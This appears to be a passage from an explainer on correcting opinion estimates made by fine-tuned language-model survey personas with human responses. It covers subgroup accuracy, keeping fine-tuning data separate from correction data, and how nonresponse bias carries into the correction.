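A correction estimated for everyone can also make estimates for one group less accurate. Krsteski and colleagues applied one to calorie estimates from models they had fine-tuned on survey answers. The error fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women, whose estimates were already fairly accurate. If the county needs a figure for each town, it has to estimate each town's correction separately, using answers from enough residents there.

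Human answers that were used to shape the personas can't also be used to correct them. A model makes smaller errors on the answers it was fitted to than on others, so the correction would be too small. Krsteski and colleagues tried different splits of 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction, and the error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Answers that a designer uses to improve a prompt also need to be kept separate from those used for correction.

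Any bias in the human sample also carries over into the correction. If opponents of contracting out are keener to answer the county's survey, the residents' average is too low, and the correction moves the personas towards the wrong figure. Tigre and Souto simulated surveys in which people's willingness to respond depended on their answer. Their 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, contained it in at most 0.2% of runs. They allow a correction only if there is a list of everyone invited, including those who did not reply. The county could use such a list to adjust for a low response among young residents, for example, but not for people being less willing to reply because of the answer they would give.
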